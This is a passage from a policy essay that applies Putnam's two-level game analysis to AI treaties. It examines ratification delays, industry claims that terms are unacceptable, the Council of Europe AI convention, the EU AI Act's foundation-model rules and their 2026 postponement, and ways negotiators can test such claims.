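These are assumptions from a scenario rather than forecasts, and Gan did not apply them to ratification. But they show why an average delay can be misleading. Ten months of Senate hearings might do little harm if they began early, while three months could be disastrous if governments waited for alarming evidence before signing.

If the leading country stops at signature to show good faith, while its rival continues until both have ratified, the rival catches up after 12 months in the model. A Senate that moved as fast as it did on New START would finish two months before then, but one that took as long as it did over the Chemical Weapons Convention would finish long after.

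If both sides stop development when they sign but inspections must wait for ratification, neither loses its position as long as both keep their word. But without monitoring, each does better in the model by secretly continuing. The wait also shortens the period in which an agreement could work. In Gan's example, a monitored pause can last until month 18.9, so a ten-month wait would leave less than nine months. Governments could reduce these risks by starting with whatever monitoring their executives can arrange without legislative approval, such as declaring the computing power in their own facilities.

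A treaty's numerical limits may also need to change faster than a legislature can vote. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate models starting at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so some researchers want governments to revise the threshold every couple of months. The Senate can't approve treaty amendments that often, so the parties would have to let a technical body change the threshold. Senators might be more reluctant to approve a limit that others could later tighten.

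The usual advantage of a ratified treaty is that it outlasts the president who signed it, but this matters less when the technology moves this quickly. An executive agreement signed in January 2027 could run for two years before Trump's successor could abandon it, which is longer than the pause in Gan's example could last.

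## Claims that industry will not accept the terms

An executive agreement can be made without a vote in Congress, but it still depends on the companies that would have to carry it out. Putnam quotes Robert Strauss as saying that during the Tokyo Round he spent as much time on industry, labour and Congress as on foreign governments.

A negotiator who says that industry won't accept the terms may be describing a serious obstacle. The claim is harder to check than one about Congress, because companies hold no recorded votes and no law sets how many of them must agree.

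### How firms ratify without a vote

AI developers can block an agreement by withholding cooperation, like the trade unions in Putnam's austerity example, and they have more to withhold than the unions did. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) compares large technology companies to medieval lords, who held land and supplied their kings with soldiers. The companies hold infrastructure, computing power and data that states need, which gives them what Bayer calls "functional sovereignty".

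Governments also depend on developers' expertise, because many of the people who know how the newest models fail work for them. A developer that answered slowly, or handed over a weaker version of its model, could make a testing agreement almost useless without openly opposing it.

Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The Act covers any developer that sells in the EU, wherever its offices are, so a company can escape it only by giving up European customers. *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports Michael Kratsios's complaint in July 2025 that American companies had to sign the EU's code of practice for AI models to reach its large market. If he was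 right that companies need that market, a threat to abandon it is weak. A threat to build the next data centre elsewhere is more credible, because the company could still sell in the country it had avoided. Such threats are therefore more effective against limits on training than against rules on what companies may sell.

Companies also spend money on politics. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending less than $300,000 on US federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. The group wants a single national standard instead of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Both sums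 date from before the main midterm campaign.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that 78 percent of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. This figure measures access to officials, not influence over their decisions. But Putnam expects that when an agreement's costs are concentrated, as those of AI limits would be, the groups it affects most will have special influence over its ratification.

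### What the claim can mean

Suppose an agreement requires every new model to pass twelve weeks of tests, starting in January. One developer needs twenty specialists to run the tests and has five, so it can't comply in January but might be able to a year later. Another has the staff to comply but doesn't want to, because it expects to lose $200 million in sales while it waits. A third has said nothing, but its government objects on its behalf because it hopes to make the developer a national champion.

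A negotiator can cite industry opposition whether the developer is understaffed, reluctant or a national champion, but only the understaffed developer is unable to comply. A reluctant developer may still be a real constraint if it has the power to defeat the agreement. With a national champion, the opposition is the government's own, so a concession to the company won't remove it.

Governments sometimes object to regulation on industry's behalf before companies do. In September 2026, President Trump wrote that strong regulation would bankrupt the leaders of the AI industry, five days after OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules.

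### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, began negotiating a treaty on AI in 2022. The United States took part as an observer, without a vote. Even so, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), based partly on interviews with people involved, concludes that the Americans and the European Commission dominated the talks.

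American officials said from the start that they could accept binding rules on public uses of AI but not on the private sector. They made an exception only for companies working on behalf of public agencies, where Congress had already granted the necessary authority. Congress was still debating wider regulation, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies.

This claim was more about legal authority than about industry, and the companies took little part in the argument. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that attended. According to Hoxtell, the companies realised early that the treaty would contain little they objected to, and many stopped coming to the plenary sessions after a draft appeared in July 2023. Their silence doesn't show that they would have accepted binding duties, since they had no reason to fight duties that the American government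 was already keeping out of the treaty.

The legal part of the claim is fairly well supported. Biden used an old defence law to make developers report large training runs, but he had no general power to impose human rights duties on private companies. He could have asked Congress for that power, though, so lacking it shows that he needed Congress's consent, not that Congress would have refused. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position, and none of them needed a vote in Congress. A British government with a majority in Parliament can usually pass the laws it wants, so Britain's support looks more like preference than inability. Hoxtell says negotiators hoped to attract countries "unwilling or politically unable" to regulate their companies, but unwillingness and inability are very different problems.

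Secrecy made the claim harder to check. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the United States had asked for and got drafting sessions open only to governments, because participating countries did not want their positions known. The drafts were confidential, so business groups and civil society organisations could not easily consult their members about them.

In June 2023 the Americans proposed that the treaty should cover AI used by or on behalf of governments, and that each country could then declare whether it would go further. The EU wanted companies covered unless a government exempted them. Euractiv noted that an opt-in would spare governments the embarrassment of exempting their companies in public. The talks stalled in January 2024, when the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan threatened not to sign a treaty that bound private companies, according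 to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in model won, but the official text (Council of Europe, 2024) is somewhat stricter than that suggests. Under Article 3, each party "shall address" the risks that private actors create. It must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change this declaration at any time. The final text therefore gives governments wide freedom in how they address these risks, but it does not let them avoid all obligations regarding private companies by declaring nothing, as the American proposal of June 2023 would have.

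The EU chose the stricter option, declaring that it would apply the treaty's obligations to companies through the AI Act (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union*, 2025). The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally.

Europe also had a domestic constraint. The Americans wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, partly so that governments that abused human rights could not join without accepting limits on those uses. But EU member states insisted that national security was their own responsibility and gave the Commission no mandate to include it, and the Americans gave way. Each side therefore won the exemption it had justified by pointing to limits at home, and each exemption weakened the treaty.

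The United States signed the treaty in September 2024, on the day it opened for signature. Two years later it was still not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The Europeans gave up uniform coverage of companies to bring in the United States, which has not yet ratified the treaty.

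### Foundation models in the EU

While these talks continued, the EU was negotiating its AI Act at home. The European Parliament wanted binding duties on foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. On 9 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed such duties in a working group of the member states. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

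The three governments then wrote a joint paper. Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported that the paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. Developers would publish model cards describing each model's capabilities and limits. The governments argued that the risks came from how people applied AI rather than from the technology. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, added that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to play "in the top AI league".

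None of the ministers Reuters quoted said that companies would refuse to comply or could not. Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral feared that heavy regulation would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese rivals. This explains why they were unwilling to comply but is weak evidence that they could not. The governments' proposal already assumed that developers could document their models.

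Fortune (2023) said that Paris and Berlin were probably protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been President Macron's digital economy minister until the year before, led its lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory goes further and says that the two companies' lobbying was decisive. The timing and the connections fit that account, but a minister could also have sincerely believed Wissing's argument without any lobbying.

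The Decoder reported that under an earlier proposal, the code of conduct would have bound only the major developers, most of them American. The three governments objected that customers might then trust smaller European developers less. If their only concern had been the burden on Mistral and Aleph Alpha, exempting smaller developers would have solved the problem. They may have been worried about trust, as they said, or expected their companies to outgrow the exemption, or wanted lighter rules for everyone.

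Mistral was also less independent of its American rivals than its role as a European champion suggested. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. The partnership weakened the argument that looser rules would give Europe an alternative to the American companies, though it had no bearing on whether Mistral could comply.

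The final AI Act made the duties binding. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can still use codes of practice to show compliance.

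All 27 governments endorsed this text on 2 February 2024, less than three months after the joint paper. The opposition of France, Germany and Italy was therefore negotiable, though it may have won them lighter duties than Parliament wanted. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code of practice in 2025, so they evidently thought they could accept the final rules. That doesn't prove they could have accepted Parliament's original ones.

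### The postponement of July 2026

The AI Act also sets duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, while those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to apply a year later.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause on AI Act rules, complaining that they were unclear and overlapped with other rules. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In November the Commission proposed one anyway, saying that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late.

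The law that changed the dates entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties would have applied. It delayed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The companies had asked for a 24-month delay.

Of the claims in these European cases, this one was the easiest for outsiders to check. Anyone could see that the standards were missing, and the bodies that were late in writing them were not the companies that wanted more time. But a missing standard doesn't make compliance impossible. Under the Act, a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply, while a company without one has to make its own case and accept more legal risk. The evidence supports a claim that compliance would have been difficult and uncertain, which is a good reason for some delay but gives little indication of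 how long it should be.

In 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that Europe should regulate applications and leave general-purpose models to codes of conduct. By the summer of 2026, the EU had postponed many of its rules on applications, but its binding rules on the models had gone ahead. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* described those rules in August 2026 as in force and backed by heavy fines.

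### Companies that asked for limits

In September 2026, some leading American developers themselves asked for restraint. On September 9, Reuters reported, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

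On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no one can enforce it in court.

These statements make it harder for an American negotiator to say that industry would reject any binding rule. They are much weaker evidence that a particular company would accept a particular burden. Suppose two rival developers would each gain 5 units if both delayed their next models for safety tests, but a developer that delayed alone would lose 10. Both can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone even though neither will delay alone.

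Now suppose the rule requires twelve weeks of tests from January. One developer planned to release a model that month and would lose 8 units of sales, which turns its gain of 5 into a loss of 3. The other released its model in December and still gains 5. The first developer now has a reason to oppose the rule it asked for, although neither developer has changed its mind about safety.

The September commitments follow this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, which each can do without falling far behind the other. Coordinating the pace of progress could require them to give up much more, and such coordination depends on what their rivals do. A company may also support national rules because it expects them to replace stricter state laws, or because it already meets the national rules and its competitors don't.

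A foreign government could therefore use these statements to ask narrower questions, such as whether OpenAI would let an outside auditor stop a release, or whether Anthropic would report an incident knowing that Beijing might hear of it. An American negotiator who said that industry refused would then have to say which companies had refused which terms.

### When a divided industry makes agreement easier

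A government can find it easier to make an agreement when its industry is divided, as an example from Putnam shows. The figures below are his, applied to an industry that must choose between mandatory tests before release, a cap on computing power, and no agreement. The shares represent political influence, because companies don't vote.

| Share of influence | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
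|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Tests | No agreement | Cap |
| 45% | Cap | No agreement | Tests |
| 10% | Cap | Tests | No agreement |

Developers with the most computing power might favour tests, since a cap would take away their main advantage. Smaller developers might favour a cap, because they can't afford the tests and a cap would hold the leaders back. The remaining 10 percent are so worried about the risks that they prefer any agreement to none.

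If the industry could choose between the two, the cap would beat tests by 55 percent to 45. But ratifiers choose between the proposed text and no agreement. The 45 percent who like tests best and the 10 percent who accept anything would support tests, for a total of 55 percent. The cap would also get 55 percent. Both are in the win-set, so the government can sign whichever one the other country prefers.

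In a more united industry, 90 percent might prefer tests, then no agreement, then a cap, while the other 10 percent have the same preferences as before. Everyone prefers tests to no agreement, but only 10 percent would accept a cap. If the other country insists on a cap, this industry prevents an agreement that the divided one would have allowed.

Putnam adds that binding instructions can destroy this advantage. If the divided industry voted internally first and told the government to accept only a cap, it would rule out tests that could have won approval. Even when a claim that industry has settled its position is accurate, there may be a second agreement that enough companies would support.

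Whether disagreement among the companies helps depends on what divides them. In Putnam's account, it helps when groups want different things, such as tests or a cap. When they all want the lightest possible burden and differ only in how much they would risk to get it, the hardliners make ratification less likely.

It also assumes that a majority is enough. That is reasonable if the government needs political support to pass a law that binds every company, since divisions within the industry then help the government. But if an agreement needs voluntary cooperation from every major developer, tests fail because 45 percent refuse them, and the cap fails for the same reason.

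American developers do seem to disagree about what kind of rule they would accept, as well as how strict it should be. When the EU published its code of practice in 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Money in American elections also went to both sides of the argument. Nobody has measured how much influence each group has, so we can't replace the 45, 45 and 10 percent with real figures. But a foreign government has some reason to look for companies that would welcome its demands, much as Putnam suggests German unions might welcome foreign pressure for a fiscal stimulus.

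A government can also lose the advantage by letting each company write the part of the agreement that affects it most. Putnam observes that the group with the greatest interest in an issue usually takes the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea talks, for example, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. If chip makers set the position on exports, cloud companies on inspections, and developers on tests, probably no other country could accept the combined demands.

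### Offers that test the claim

An offer of help can test a claim about industry in much the same way as a claim about a legislature. The developers in the twelve-week test example would respond differently to each remedy.

A phase-in period helps a developer that has five specialist testers and needs twenty, because it can use an extra year to hire and train the rest. A developer that is merely reluctant would also welcome the delay, so accepting it proves little. The counterpart learns more by attaching conditions, such as requiring companies to report every quarter how many testers they have hired. If a company accepts the delay and hires nobody, lack of time was probably not its reason for objecting.

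The EU's postponement offers such a test. If the missing standards were the real obstacle, companies should stop asking for delay once the standards exist. If they ask for another pause in 2027 when the standards are available, they were objecting to the duties.

The EU tried something similar in the Council of Europe talks. According to National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, the EU proposed letting governments exempt private entities from some obligations for a limited time. This should have been useful to a government that only needed time to pass a law, but not to one that didn't intend to bind its companies or doubted that its legislature ever would. The final text has no time limit, which is some evidence that the American position wasn't only about timing, but it doesn't show whether the president or Congress was unwilling.

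Phase-ins are also riskier for AI than for most products, because the models that go untested in the meantime may be dangerous. Governments can reduce the risk by postponing only the requirements that companies can't yet meet. For example, a developer that lacks testers can still report incidents from the first day.

Compensation addresses the objection of the developer that expects to lose $200 million. If it would accept the tests in return for that sum, the obstacle was the cost. The understaffed developer would still miss the January deadline unless it could use the money to hire testers who were already trained. Compensation would not change the position of a government that simply wants its national champion to win.

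A government could discourage companies from exaggerating their losses by compensating them only for losses that an auditor confirms. Alternatively, it could replace money with trained testers or computing time that are of little use for anything else.

The other country can sometimes offer something that the home government can't. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. At home, nobody can trade tougher rules for access to a foreign market, but an international agreement can include both. Nvidia, for instance, might accept a training cap that reduced demand for its chips in America if it could sell more of them to China. Members of Congress from both parties want tighter limits on those sales, so an offer that satisfied Nvidia could lose support in Congress.

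**Equal duties on foreign rivals** are a way to test the complaint that Mistral and Aleph Alpha made. Suppose the reluctant developer expects to lose $150 million from customers switching to foreign rivals that don't have to run the tests, and $50 million from the delay itself. If the rivals have to run the same tests, the loss should fall to about $50 million. If the company still demands $200 million, it was not mainly worried about its rivals.

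The same rules may still affect companies differently. The AI Act already applied to American developers that sold in Europe, so Mistral could be at a disadvantage there only because of its size, since the same paperwork costs a small company a larger share of its income. Outside Europe, its rivals could avoid the Act altogether. Governments can address the paperwork burden with a threshold that exempts small developers, and the rivals' advantage abroad with an international agreement.

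An agreement between the United States and China would bind the Chinese rivals that American developers mention most. That should weaken the developers' objection if they believe China will enforce its side. If they don't, it would help to offer better inspection, which would require American companies to open their own data centres too. A developer that demands proof of Chinese compliance but refuses inspection at home rules out any agreement that could resolve its objection.
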